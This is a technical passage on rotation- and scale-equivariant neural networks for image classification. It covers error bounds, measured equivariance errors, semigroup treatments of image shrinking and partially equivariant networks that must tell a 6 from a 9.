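Diaconu and Worrall measured such failures by rotating a whole validation set and plotting the error against the angle. They trained networks with eight orientations on upright images. When the networks rotated their filters by standard formulas, the error on MNIST was 7 to 10 percentage points higher at the worst angle than at the best. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 30 to 40 points, although the same networks classified about 90 percent of the upright photographs correctly.

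Diaconu and Worrall's own method learns the rotated versions of a set of basis filters from pairs of rotated images. It reduced the differences to about 2 and 20 points. The successful version learned only the angles below 90 degrees and produced the others by exact quarter turns. A version that learned all eight angles was less equivariant. They suspect that small asymmetries between its filters let the network use the upright orientation of the training images, much as the networks of Edixhoven and colleagues used an unsuitable image width. The equivariance error grew from layer to layer in all the networks.

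Adding rotated training images flattened the error curves, and Weiler and Cesa's networks had this advantage. But a flat curve shows only average error, and a guarantee for a single image requires a bound on how much that image's scores can change under rotation.

### A bound for one layer

*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* gives such a limit for the output of a single steerable convolution. The theorem compares two results at each pixel. One comes from convolving the original map, and the other from transforming the map, convolving it and transforming the result back. For a rotation by θ combined with a shift, the largest difference is at most

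K (Δ(shift, θ) + Δ(θ) + n_a^(−α)) Σ_p |z(p)|.

The sum adds the sizes of all values in the input map. Δ(shift, θ) is the worst-case resampling error from moving the whole map, and Δ(θ) is the error from turning the patch under the filter. n_a is the number of angles at which the program samples each ring when it builds the filter, and α describes how smooth the interpolation is.

Both Δ terms vanish for quarter turns combined with whole-pixel shifts. The third term remains in the formula, but a separate result in the same paper shows that the filter is exactly steerable for quarter turns if they also map the sampled angles onto each other, which they do whenever n_a is a multiple of 4.

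For other angles, bilinear interpolation has α = 1, so doubling the number of sampled angles halves the third term. Nearest-neighbour interpolation has α = 0, and the third term is always 1, because the interpolated value jumps when the sampled point crosses from one pixel to the next. Two arbitrarily close points can therefore differ by the full contrast between two pixels. Finer sampling does not reduce the bound in this case. The paper concludes that it does not reduce the error either, but a ring crosses only a few pixel borders, so the sum over sampled angles still converges as their number grows, although the jumps in the Δ terms remain.

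More pixels don't reduce the Δ terms either, and the sum over the map grows with the number of pixels. Under the theorem, K depends only on the filter's radius, the dimension, the interpolation method and the largest weights, but its value isn't given, so the bound can't be calculated for a trained layer. The bound also leaves out the nonlinearity that follows the convolution.

### A bound for a whole network

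Xie and colleagues bound the error of a complete network for super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image while restoring plausible detail. It consists of equivariant convolutional layers and a second part that computes a colour for any point between the original pixels. If the network uses N orientations, then for a rotation by any angle, the error at each point is at most

K₁δ + K₂/N,

where δ is the distance between neighbouring pixels. For the network's own N rotations, the second term disappears. With two or four orientations, those rotations are half or quarter turns, and the error is zero. Eight orientations thus remove the second term for a 45-degree turn but not the first.

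Halving the pixel spacing halves the first term, apart from smaller corrections, and doubling the number of orientations halves the second. The bound improves with resolution because the theorem assumes the image samples a smooth scene whose brightness changes at a limited rate.

Xie and colleagues give formulas for both constants, but the results are far too large to be useful. K₁ contains a product with one factor for each convolutional layer, equal to the number of input channels times the number of filter entries times the largest filter value. With 64 channels, 5 by 5 filters and a largest value of 0.025, which is roughly typical at the start of training, each factor is 64 × 25 × 0.025 = 40. For fifteen such layers, the product is about 10²⁴.

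K₂ grows much more slowly with depth. For 16 layers of this kind and an image of 48 by 48 pixels, the formula gives about 116,000 times G, where G limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the features at one pixel. Finding a G that is valid for every possible input is itself hard. K₁ also depends on how quickly the true scene changes between pixels, which cannot be determined from the stored image. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work to show that K₁ is finite. This is enough to prove that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer, but a certificate would need a number small enough to compare with the margin.

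The measured errors are much smaller than these constants suggest. Xie and colleagues added equivariance to three existing networks and measured the average absolute difference between the two outputs, relative to the size of the output. For one, LIIF, equivariance reduced the error at quarter turns from 0.197 to about 0.01 after training. The error did not reach zero because the program adds about 10⁻⁷ to the coordinates, which presumably determines which of two equally distant pixels it uses.

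In tests of the untrained networks at rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, the average error fell from 0.944 to 0.186 for LIIF but only from 1.123 to 0.704 for another network, OPE. These averages include quarter turns, so the errors at odd multiples of 45 degrees are larger than these figures. The same kind of bound applies to both networks, but their reduced errors differ by almost a factor of four.

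### Measurements from 2026

Zaheer and colleagues published the most detailed of these measurements in June 2026, for their vision transformer REViT. A transformer uses attention, which calculates how much information each part of an image should take from every other part. In REViT, these calculations compare pairs of positions and orientations. When the image turns by one of the network's angles, both members of a pair turn together, so the comparison gives the same result. REViT also omits the usual labels for absolute position, which would break the symmetry.

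For each dataset, Zaheer and colleagues rotated 1,024 test images by every angle in the network's group. They measured the average difference in the features just before classification and counted how often the label stayed the same.

| Images | Feature error, quarter turns | Feature error, 45-degree steps | Same label, quarter turns | Same label, 45-degree steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 0.000015 | 0.019 | 100% | 99.4% |
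| CIFAR-10 | 0.000019 | 0.044 | 100% | 100% |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.000044 | 0.040 | 100% | 99.7% |
| PatchCamelyon, strided first layer | 0.043 | 0.065 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The quarter-turn errors in the upper three rows are small enough to be rounding error. The 45-degree average includes three quarter turns and four other angles. If no digit changed its label at the quarter turns, about 98.9 percent kept their labels at the other four angles.

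The last row shows that even the quarter-turn guarantee can easily fail. PatchCamelyon images are 96 pixels wide, and at that width a first layer with a stride of 2 and an odd filter width does not meet the stride condition. This probably explains why the feature error rose about a thousandfold. Because 99.5 percent of the labels stayed the same, someone who checked only the labels of a few hundred images could easily miss the fault.

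Feature errors do not reliably predict label changes. On CIFAR-10, an eight-orientation convolutional network had a smaller feature error than REViT (0.023 against 0.044) but kept only 94.7 percent of its labels, while REViT kept all of them. The two networks may scale their features differently or have different margins.

Zaheer and colleagues also tested rotations by completely random angles, with a mirror reflection added half the time. The label stayed the same in 97.2 percent of cases with four orientations, 96.1 percent with eight and 99.9 percent with twelve, compared with 85.4 percent for an ordinary transformer. The result for twelve orientations may be partly due to easier images, because the other tests of that version used only handwritten digits. More orientations did not consistently help, and none of these percentages guarantees that the label of a particular image will stay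 the same.

REViT's accuracy on rotated MNIST levelled off as orientations were added, much as the convolutional networks' accuracy had in 2019. Its test error was 1.27 percent with four orientations, 1.08 with eight, 0.99 with twelve and 1.11 with sixteen. In small versions of the network, going from four orientations to eight doubled the computation and memory.

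## Resizing an image with scale-equivariant networks

Rotating an image by 90 degrees keeps every pixel value, and rotating it by 45 degrees keeps most of the detail. Shrinking an image removes detail by design, and enlarging the result cannot restore it. Scale-equivariant networks therefore need a different theory from rotation-equivariant ones, and their guarantees depend on how the software shrinks the image.

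### Why shrinking cannot be undone

Suppose a program halves a row of pixels by replacing each pair with its average. Two different rows can then shrink to the same one:

2 4 6 8 → 3 7

3 3 7 7 → 3 7

Nobody can tell from the row 3 7 alone which original it came from. Enlarging it by copying each pixel gives 3 3 7 7, which matches the second original row but not the first.

Shrinking steps can be combined, even though they can't always be undone. Halving a row of pixels 2, 4, 6, 8 by averaging neighboring pairs gives 3, 7, and halving it again gives 5. This is also the average of all four original pixels, so two halvings equal one reduction to a quarter. A set of transformations that can be combined but not necessarily undone is called a semigroup. Its action on images follows the same rule as a group action, T_s(T_t x) = T_st x, but the transformations need not have inverses.

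If a classifier's label never changes when an image shrinks, it must give the two rows above the same label, because they share a shrunken version. An exactly invariant classifier can therefore use only the detail that survives at the smallest size in its range. Rahman and Yeh (2023), in *Truly Scale-Equivariant Deep Nets with Fourier Layers*, point out that if the range goes down to a single pixel, the prediction can depend only on the image's average brightness.

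### Blurring before shrinking

The simplest way to halve an image is to keep every second pixel, but this can change the picture completely. The stripes 0 8 0 8 0 8 0 8 become 0 0 0 0, or 8 8 8 8 if they are shifted by one pixel. This is called aliasing. Blurring the image first prevents it by turning the stripes into an even grey of about 4.

Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, built a network around this kind of shrinking. They use a Gaussian blur, a weighted average whose weights fall off in a bell curve. An image and all its blurred versions form its Gaussian scale-space. Each version's level t is the variance of its blur, which is the square of the blur's width. Blurring with variance s and then with variance t is the same as blurring once with variance s + t. For example, blurs of width 3 and 4 combine into one of width 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

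To decide how much blur to apply, Worrall and Welling assume that the image already contains a small blur s₀, set by the size of its pixels. Shrinking by a factor a (½ for halving) also narrows this blur, from s₀ to a²s₀. The shrunken image should have the level s₀ again, so the program first adds a blur t that satisfies a²(t + s₀) = s₀. This gives

t(a) = s₀/a² − s₀.

With the paper's value of s₀ = ¼, halving an image requires a blur of t = 0.75, and shrinking it to a quarter requires t = 3.75. Enlarging it would require a negative t, but blurring cannot sharpen an image, so the theory covers only shrinking.

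The formula makes the steps combine correctly. After one halving, each pixel is twice as wide, so a second blur of 0.75 counts as 4 × 0.75 = 3 on the original grid. The total is 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, the same blur that a single reduction to a quarter requires.

That calculation is exact in the continuous plane. Worrall and Welling use a version of the Gaussian designed for pixel grids, for which blurs on the same grid still add up exactly. But when an image is halved twice, the second blur is applied to only every second pixel of the original grid, so the result differs slightly from that of a single reduction to a quarter of the size. A wave four pixels long, with the values 1 0 −1 0 repeated, should ideally become zero everywhere. It becomes a constant 0.105 after two halvings and 0.024 after a single reduction. For a wave sixteen pixels long, the remaining heights are 0.758 and 0.752, respectively.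 As with rotation, the error is much smaller for smooth images than for finely patterned ones.

### Transforming the image instead of the filter

A group convolution turns the filter and leaves the image alone. The proof that it is equivariant substitutes h = uk in a sum, and solving for k means undoing the transformation u. Shrinking has no inverse, so this step fails. Worrall and Welling therefore leave the filter w alone and transform the image x:

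(w ⋆ x)(s) = Σ_p w(p) (T_s x)(p).

Here p runs over the pixels and s over all permitted combinations of shrinking and shifting. They call this operation a semigroup correlation. If the input has already been shrunk by t, then

(w ⋆ T_t x)(s) = Σ_p w(p) (T_s T_t x)(p) = Σ_p w(p) (T_st x)(p) = (w ⋆ x)(st).

Every value in the output for the shrunken image therefore already appears in the output for the original, at the combined transformation st. The proof requires only the rule for combining transformations. Rotations and shifts, unlike shrinking, have inverses, so for them it makes no difference whether the filter or the image moves.

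In practice, the network first computes a stack of blurred copies z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, where z_k has the blur needed for shrinking by 2^k. A later layer then computes, at level k and position q,

(w ⋆ z)_k(q) = Σ_ℓ Σ_p w_ℓ(p) z_(k+ℓ)(2^k p + q).

At higher levels, the same filter is applied to blurrier maps, at pixels that lie farther apart. The layer needs no further blurring, which would take a lot of computation if repeated throughout the network. Halving the input shifts the maps by one level, so level k for the halved image matches every second pixel of level k + 1 for the original. Because resizing only moves values inside the network, pointwise nonlinearities preserve equivariance.

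### The two ends of the range

The proof assumes infinitely many levels, but a program can compute only finitely many. Worrall and Welling used four in their trained networks. To measure the error this causes, they took untrained networks of one to three layers with eight levels and compared the maps for shrunken images with the values the theory predicts. The average difference was below 1 percent of the maps' magnitude, but it rose steeply wherever a filter reached past the last level. Worrall and Welling limit this error by letting filters span at most two levels and alternating these with filters that span only one.

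The other end of the range is the full-resolution image, and adding levels cannot extend the range past it. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Equivariant U-Net*, showed that because of this limit, pooling over the levels in the last step does not make a network fully invariant to scale. Suppose a feature's strongest responses at four levels, from sharpest to blurriest, are 5, 9, 4 and 2. Halving the image shifts the list to 9, 4, 2 and a new value at the blurriest level. The maximum is still 9, unless the new value is larger. Another halving removes the 9, and the maximum will probably drop. An average generally changes at the first halving. Sangalli and colleagues note that earlier papers did not mention this flaw, and that it comes with the semigroup approach.

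Worrall and Welling also tested whether the design improves accuracy. On the PatchCamelyon tissue images, their network classified 88.1 percent correctly, compared with 87.0 percent for an ordinary counterpart. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, it scored 63.5 in mean average precision, compared with 50.0 for an ordinary network with the same number of channels. A version whose filters never spanned two levels scored slightly higher, at 64.8. Worrall and Welling caution that limited computing resources kept the networks small and that the literature contains better results. Neither experiment resized the test images, so the gains don't measure invariance.

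### Filters at several sizes

*Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) starts from the continuous plane, where an image x has a value at every point p. Resizing the image by any positive factor s replaces x(p) with x(p/s). This loses no information, since enlarging by a factor of 2 exactly undoes shrinking by a factor of 2. The resizings therefore form a group, and a group convolution works.

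The network applies each filter at several sizes. Let w_σ be the filter at size σ, scaled so that its total weight stays the same. Then

(T_s x) ⋆ w_σ = T_s (x ⋆ w_(σ/s)).

For s = ½, a filter of size σ therefore responds to a half-size object as a filter of size 2σ responds to the full-size one. Like rotation-steerable filters, these filters come from formulas, so a program can compute them at any size without interpolating. The ratio between neighbouring sizes can thus be any number above 1, whereas Worrall and Welling's method needs whole-number reduction factors such as 2, 4 and 8.

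On real images, the equation holds only for some resizing factors, and only approximately. The network's filter sizes increase by a constant ratio, so the theory covers only resizing by powers of that ratio. Because the number of sizes is finite, resizing moves some responses out of the range at one end and brings in others at the other end. The pixel grid also cannot hold all the detail of a shrunken image or a small filter.

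Sosnovik and colleagues measured the combined error of untrained networks on photographs. It was not much above 6 percent even with 50 layers, but it grew when they shrank the input more than sixteenfold. Because the measure uses squared differences, 6 percent corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percent of the features' size. An error of that size may be small enough for good accuracy, but it is far too large to guarantee scale equivariance.

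Sosnovik and colleagues' results on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs in ten classes, suggest how much the ends of the scale range matter. An ordinary network misclassified 11.48 percent of the test images, and a scale-equivariant one misclassified 10.83 percent. When the filters also combined neighbouring scales, the error rose to 14.08 percent. Sosnovik and colleagues attribute this rise to a larger equivariance error, which arises because such filters reach past the last scale. The best version took the maximum over scales several times between layers and misclassified 8.51 percent.

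They also tested digits scaled to between 30 and 100 percent of their original size inside a fixed black frame. The best scale-equivariant network had an error of 2.08 percent, against 2.56 percent for the ordinary one. Training on additional resized copies lowered these errors to 1.76 and 1.96 percent. The ordinary network trained with the extra copies beat the equivariant one trained without them, but combining the two methods worked best.

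### Training at one size and testing at others

In those accuracy tests, the training images covered the same sizes as the test images. A harder test is to train a network on images of a single size and then test it on images of other sizes.

Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces*, did this with drawings of disks and stars. They also replaced the Gaussian blur, which rounds off the points of a star, with a quadratic dilation:

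(D_t x)(p) = max_q [x(p − q) − |q|²/(4ct)].

A dilation subtracts from each nearby pixel's value a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, then keeps the highest result. The network learns the constant c. Two dilations in a row equal one larger dilation, as with Gaussian blurs, but dilations preserve the dents between the points of a star for longer. The proof assumes a continuous image resized as x(p/s), which the program approximates on pixels.

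The networks were trained on 10,000 drawings with shapes of one size to label every pixel as disk, star or background. In the test drawings, each shape was scaled independently to between a quarter and four times the training size. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| Network | Training size | Half to double | A quarter to four times |
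|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| No smoothing | 0.993 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| U-Net | 0.993 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The third network applies its filters at several scales without smoothing the image, and it did about as well as the Gaussian version. Most of the gain over the ordinary networks must therefore come from reusing the filters at several scales. Smoothing matters for the theory, but these simple shapes have little fine texture that could cause aliasing.

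The U-Net in the table is a standard network for labelling pixels, which shrinks its internal maps and later enlarges them again. Sangalli and colleagues (2022) make it approximately scale-equivariant. They define resizing as keeping every 2^k-th pixel without blurring the image first. Under this definition, skipping pixels inside the network is equivariant, but ordinary max pooling is not. Enlarging the maps is generally not equivariant either. If two different images agree at every second pixel, keeping only those pixels makes them identical, so enlarging them afterwards gives the same result for both. Enlarging first and then shrinking gives back the two different images. Sangalli and colleagues prove that enlarging is equivariant if the image is itself an enlarged version of a smaller one, but they admit that real images never meet this condition.

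They treat the first step, which computes the blurred copies, as exact, but it is not exact on pixels. If a program shrinks the stripes 0 8 0 8 by keeping every second pixel, the shrunken image is black and so are all its blurred copies. Blurring the original first and then keeping every second pixel gives a grey of about 4.

The network still performed much better at new sizes than the ordinary U-Net. Sangalli and colleagues trained it on pictures of cats and dogs at one size and tested it at sizes from a quarter to four times the original. Training an ordinary U-Net on the whole range of sizes narrowed the gap but reduced its accuracy at the original size. At the largest sizes, this U-Net outperformed the equivariant network, unless the equivariant network had been trained with some of its scale levels randomly switched off.

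Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, ran several copies of an 18-layer network in parallel, with shared weights but different filter sizes. If an image grows by a factor S, the copy with filter size Sσ computes for the new image exactly what the copy with filter size σ computed for the old one. Taking the maximum or an average over the copies then makes the scores invariant.

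Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove this for a continuous image, any scaling factor S and a continuous range of filter sizes. For discrete filter sizes, they prove it only when S is a power of the ratio between neighbouring sizes. Even then, the result strictly requires infinitely many copies, because resizing the image by one such ratio shifts one copy off the end of the range. Their networks had six copies, with neighbouring sizes differing by a factor of √2, and one copy at the fine end served only as a buffer.

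Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on photographs from STL-10 at the original size and tested on nine versions of the test set, from half to double that size. At the original size, accuracy was 88.2 to 89.5 percent, depending on how the network pooled over the copies. Enlarging the images up to double size did not lower accuracy, except slightly with average pooling. Shrinking them towards half size lowered it by up to 9 to 11.5 points. They attribute this fall to the pixel grid and possibly to the mirrored borders that fill the frame around smaller images. The semigroup view predicts this asymmetry, because enlarging a photograph keeps all the detail, which the larger filters can detect, while shrinking it destroys some.

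As with rotation, a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that each photograph kept its label.

### A network that is exact on pixels

Rahman and Yeh define shrinking directly on the pixel grid instead of on the continuous plane. They use the discrete Fourier transform to write an image as a sum of waves, remove every wave too fine for the new grid, and then sample what is left. Shrinking an image in two stages gives exactly the same result as shrinking it to the final size in one, because both leave the same waves.

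A network is equivariant to this kind of shrinking if each wave in its output depends only on input waves that are equally fine or coarser. Shrinking the image then removes only waves that the remaining output doesn't depend on. An ordinary convolution meets this condition if it treats the image as wrapping around at the edges, because it then only multiplies each wave by a number.

Replacing negative values with zero fails the test because the result depends on whether it is done before or after shrinking. The row 1 −1 1 −1 is the finest wave the grid can hold. Shrinking it to half its length removes the wave and leaves 0 0, which the nonlinearity does not change. Applying the nonlinearity first gives 1 0 1 0, which shrinks to ½ ½. The results differ because the nonlinearity turns the fine wave into overall brightness, which shrinking does not remove.

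Rahman and Yeh make the nonlinearity scale-equivariant by building its output one frequency at a time. For each frequency, they remove all higher frequencies from the input, apply the nonlinearity and keep only that frequency from the result. To save computation, they do this only for chosen image sizes, so the equivariance guarantee covers only those sizes. They treat pooling the same way, but a pooling layer with a window of w pixels is equivariant only at sizes divisible by w.

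On digits at every size from 8 by 8 to 28 by 28 pixels, the trained network had an equivariance error of 0.00 and classified 98.9 percent correctly. DISCO, an earlier scale-equivariant network, had an error of 0.44 and an accuracy of 98.6 percent. Rahman and Yeh then repeated the experiment, shrinking the digits with a Gaussian blur instead of the ideal filter. Image software often uses such a blur because the ideal filter leaves visible ripples around sharp edges. Accuracy hardly changed, at 98.8 percent, but the equivariance error rose to 0.05. This measure squares the differences, so an error of 0.05 means the features differed by about 22 percent of their size.

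The guarantee covers the network's features, not the label it predicts. Rahman and Yeh consider full invariance undesirable because the network could then classify a sharp image no more accurately than its smallest version. Their classifier makes a separate prediction for each size, and an extra term in the training loss penalises it for doing worse on a larger version of an image than on a smaller one. On the digits of all sizes, the larger version had an equal or lower loss in 97 percent of comparisons, against 66 percent for Sosnovik and colleagues' network.

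### Which resizing each proof covers

| Network | Definition of resizing | Sizes covered | On pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep scale-spaces | Gaussian blur by t(a), then keep every 2^k-th pixel | Reductions by powers of 2 | Approximate |
| Filters at several sizes | x(p/s) in the continuous plane | Powers of a chosen ratio | Approximate |
| Dilation network | x(p/s) in the continuous plane | Reductions by powers of 2 | Approximate |
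| Scale-equivariant U-Net | Keep every 2^k-th pixel, no blur | Reductions by powers of 2 | Approximate |
| Gaussian derivative network | x(p/s) in the continuous plane | Powers of √2 with the six copies | Approximate |
| Fourier layers | Remove waves too fine for the new grid, then sample | A chosen list of sizes | Exact for features |

Shrinking an image leaves it with fewer pixels, but many classifiers accept only one size. Padding the smaller image to the original size adds a border, which none of these definitions includes. The border can also affect the final pooling. An object shrunk to half its width covers a quarter of the area, so average pooling over the whole frame gives about a quarter of the original value, while max pooling can give the same value. Enlarging an image within a fixed frame pushes its outer parts out of view.

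### What a network can promise

Exact invariance of the label is possible over a limited range of sizes, and it doesn't need a special network. A program can shrink every input to the smallest size in the range, say 48 by 48 pixels, and then run any classifier. Under Rahman and Yeh's definition of shrinking, a 96-pixel photograph and its 80-pixel reduction both shrink to the same 48-pixel image, so they get the same label. This is a form of canonicalization, and its drawback is that the classifier can't use the extra detail in larger images. Every exactly invariant design has this drawback, because it must give each image the same label as that image's smallest version.

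A usable guarantee therefore has to specify the resizing procedure, including the filter, and the range of sizes. It also has to match what the deployed software does. For example, averaging pairs of pixels turns the stripes 0 8 0 8 into 4 4, while keeping every second pixel, starting with the first, gives 0 0, so invariance to one operation does not guarantee invariance to the other.

Resizing a photograph cannot reproduce the effect of zooming with a camera or walking towards an object, because a closer view reveals detail that was not in the first photograph. When the camera moves, nearby objects also grow faster than distant ones. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) study such local changes in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*. These changes do not form a group, because a growing object can hide another. The researchers therefore approximate them with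 smooth stretching that never folds or covers any part of the image, which does form a group, and train a module to bring a network's internal maps to a standard form. The module improved both accuracy and consistency on ImageNet for four existing transformers. Rahman and colleagues use "equivariance" only for exact equality and call what they measured "consistency", which has no mathematical guarantee.

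## Telling a 6 from a 9

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network that is exactly invariant to half turns must get one of them wrong. The same is true of n and u, and of up and down arrows. Telling such pairs apart requires a network that ignores some changes of orientation and responds to others, which limits what anyone can prove about it.

### The cost of full invariance

Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, measured this limitation with a task called MNIST6-180. They used only the sixes from MNIST and rotated them by angles from the whole circle. The correct label is 6 if the rotation is at most 90 degrees either way, and 9 otherwise. Half of every orbit therefore has the label 6 and half has the label 9, so an invariant classifier cannot do better than 50 percent. A network equivariant to rotations and shifts scored 50.0 percent. On a companion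 task, telling mirrored sixes from ordinary ones, a reflection-equivariant network also scored 50.0 percent.

Real sixes and nines are easier to tell apart because they differ in handwriting, and the exactly invariant network in Edixhoven's thesis could rely on these differences. MNIST6-180 removes them by making its nines out of sixes.

Two quarter turns make a half turn, so on a square pixel grid every group of exact rotations contains the half turn, except the group that contains only the rotation by 0 degrees. A classifier that separates any 6 from the same image upside down therefore cannot be exactly invariant to quarter turns or half turns. It can still be invariant to left-right mirroring, but not to up-down mirroring as well, because the two together make a half turn.

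A network can keep its earlier layers exactly equivariant and use orientation only in the last one, as in the version of ConvNeXt that gave Hölzl and colleagues their largest gain. If the network pools over positions before the last layer, a quarter turn of the image only reorders that layer's inputs. Running the network once and repeating the last layer on the reordered inputs then gives the labels for all four orientations. Checking which images keep their label therefore takes little extra compute, although the design no longer guarantees that all of them do.

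### Why a partial promise must depend on the image

The problem remains with smaller angles because small rotations add up, as in the earlier example with steps of 10 degrees. If every image kept its label under every ideal rotation of up to 1 degree, an upside-down 6 would still be labelled 6. With pixel images, each step also adds some blur, but the result should be labelled 9 as long as people can still read it.

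The same reasoning applies to equivariance. If f(gx) = g'f(x) and f(hx) = h'f(x) for every input x, then

f(ghx) = g'f(hx) = g'h'f(x).

If a network is exactly equivariant to two transformations, it is also exactly equivariant to their combination and to the inverse of each. The exact symmetries of a network therefore always form a group. The rotations between −90 and 90 degrees do not form a group, so no network can be exactly equivariant to these rotations alone.

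A guarantee can still cover every image if it limits how much the scores change instead of requiring the label to stay the same. Suppose a network gives an upright 6 a score of 7.1 for the label 6 and 4.3 for the label 9, and turning the image upside down swaps these scores. Each score must then change by 2.8 over 180 degrees. A limit of 0.1 per degree allows this, since a score can change by up to 18 over that rotation. A limit of 0.01 per degree doesn't, since a score can change by at most 1.8.

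A guarantee about the label has to depend on the image. Let r(x) be the largest angle by which we can rotate image x in either direction without changing its label along the way. After a rotation by an angle a, at least r(x) − |a| of this range remains. For an ideal classifier on MNIST6-180, r is 90 degrees for an upright 6, 30 degrees for a 6 tilted by 60 degrees, and zero at the decision boundary. A 7 could have an unlimited range. Certificates for a limited range of angles can vary with the image in this way because each one covers a single image.

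### Learning which orientations to keep

Romero and Lohit's solution is the Partial G-CNN. Its layers work like group convolutions, but they compute outputs only for a learned subset of orientations. When the image is rotated, some responses leave the subset and others enter it, which lets later layers detect the rotation.

In the quarter-turn example with the 3 by 3 image, the largest values in the four orientation maps are 6, 7, 5 and 8, for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A quarter turn of the image moves each value to the next orientation. The table gives the overall maximum when a layer keeps only some of the maps.

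| Orientations kept | Original image | After a quarter turn | After a half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0° and 90° | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 0° and 180° | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Keeping rotations of 0 and 90 degrees lets the network tell the image from its upside-down copy. But the result also changes after a quarter turn, even though the layer kept that orientation. Keeping 0 and 180 degrees gives exact invariance to half turns, because these two rotations form a group. Romero and Lohit note that partial equivariance is generally approximate and is exact only if the subset kept is a group.

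The network learns the subset during training. For rotations, each layer applies its filters at angles θz, where z is a random number between −1 and 1 and θ is a limit learned along with the weights. If θ is 180 degrees, the layer uses the whole circle, and if θ falls to 0, it uses only the upright orientation. For finite sets of transformations, the network instead learns a probability of keeping each one. Romero and Lohit found these probabilities unstable to train, so they reduced the learning rate for them tenfold.

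The Partial G-CNN scored 100.0 percent on both tasks where the fully equivariant networks had scored 50.0. It also did better on photographs, where up and down usually matter. In a small network with rotations and reflections, partial equivariance raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.8 to 61.5 percent, while accuracy on rotated MNIST hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a deeper network scored 90.6 percent with full rotation equivariance and 92.0 with partial equivariance, compared with 91.2 for an ordinary network.

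Adjusting equivariance in every layer also worked better on these photographs than dropping it only at the end. On CIFAR-10, the small network scored 90.1 percent with learned subsets and 87.4 percent when a learned final step replaced the invariant pooling.

Little can be proved about the network after training. If any layer learns a range of angles narrower than the full circle, the network loses its exact guarantee for all rotations, and wider ranges in later layers cannot restore it. Even if every layer keeps the full circle, equivariance holds only on average over the random angles, and a single run can deviate. Romero and Lohit derive a formula for how much a layer's output changes as responses enter and leave its learned range. The change grows with the rotation and is larger for narrower ranges, but the formula does not prove that the predicted label stays the same.

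### Letting the image set the range

A Partial G-CNN uses the same range of angles for every image, so narrowing the range to tell a 6 from a 9 also weakens the guarantee for a 7. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines partial equivariance by images instead of angles. The network must be exactly equivariant for a chosen set of images and may have an error of up to ε for the rest. For handwritten digits, the set would contain everything except sixes and nines. A Partial G-CNN with a narrowed range doesn't meet this definition for any non-empty set.

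In Kim and colleagues' network, each layer computes its range of angles from the previous layer's output. The training loss penalizes using some angles more than others, so the range stays wide unless narrowing it helps classification. Kim and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the part that chooses the range might overfit and become a classifier itself.

They prove that a layer is exactly equivariant for a set of inputs if the distribution of angles rotates with the input. For a 7, this holds if the layer uses the full circle for the 7 and all its rotated copies. The proof assumes that the network has learned to meet this condition. If the layer used a slightly narrower range for a 7 lying on its side, the guarantee of exact equivariance would not hold for that 7. Sampling the angles adds more error.

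In *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption for networks that remove noise or rain from photographs. Their network chooses a transformation group for each image, and the theory assumes that it chooses the same group for every transformed copy of that image.

For quarter turns, a designer could meet this condition exactly by using an invariant network to select the images whose labels shouldn't change when they are turned. Those images would go to an invariant classifier and the rest to an ordinary one. A 7 and its turned copies would all go to the invariant classifier and get the same label. A 6 and its upside-down copy would both go to the ordinary classifier, which could label them differently. The guarantee would hold for every image sent to the invariant classifier, even if the first network should have sent it to the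 ordinary one.

### Adding an unconstrained path

Instead of restricting the orientations, one can add an ordinary, non-equivariant path to an equivariant network:

f(x) = f_eq(x) + λ f_free(x).

Finzi, Benton and Wilson introduced a widely used version, Residual Pathway Priors, in 2021. It places an ordinary layer beside each equivariant one and favours the equivariant layer during training.

The guarantees that remain depend on the size of the unconstrained path. In the simplest case, f_eq is an invariant classifier, and the path can change each of its class scores by at most B. By the usual margin rule, a 7 keeps its label in every orientation if its invariant margin exceeds 2B. For a 6, the invariant scores for the labels 6 and 9 would be close together, so the path's contribution would determine which is higher. This certifies some images and lets the label depend on orientation for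 others, but it requires a firm limit on the path. If paths run beside every layer and their weights can grow freely, the bound is likely to be too large to use.

### Penalising the part that breaks symmetry

*Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, January 2026) proposed a method that needs no second path. It splits each layer into an equivariant part and a remainder, and penalises the size of the remainder during training.

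The equivariant part of a layer is the average of its weights over the group. For example, take a 2×2 filter that turns one image into one map and has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). Averaging it over the four quarter turns gives 0.5 everywhere, which is the closest equivariant filter. The remainder has rows (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), and the penalty pushes these values towards zero. The calculation uses only the weights, so it needs no extra runs on rotated images.

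Berndt and Stühmer prove that a layer's worst equivariance error over the group is between one and two times the size of the remainder. For a whole network, the error is at most a constant times the sum of the remainders. This error is an average over inputs, so even a very small value does not certify a particular image.

Deleting the remainders after training restores exact equivariance, provided that the rest of the network is equivariant. Berndt and Stühmer tried this on three ordinary networks that remove the streaks metal implants cause in CT scans. Deleting everything that was not equivariant to quarter turns changed the image quality of one network from 41.4 to 41.6 decibels and of another from 42.4 to 41.4. The third network's quality fell from 42.1 to 23.6, so one has to measure the loss in quality before relying on the restored guarantee.

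### How much to relax

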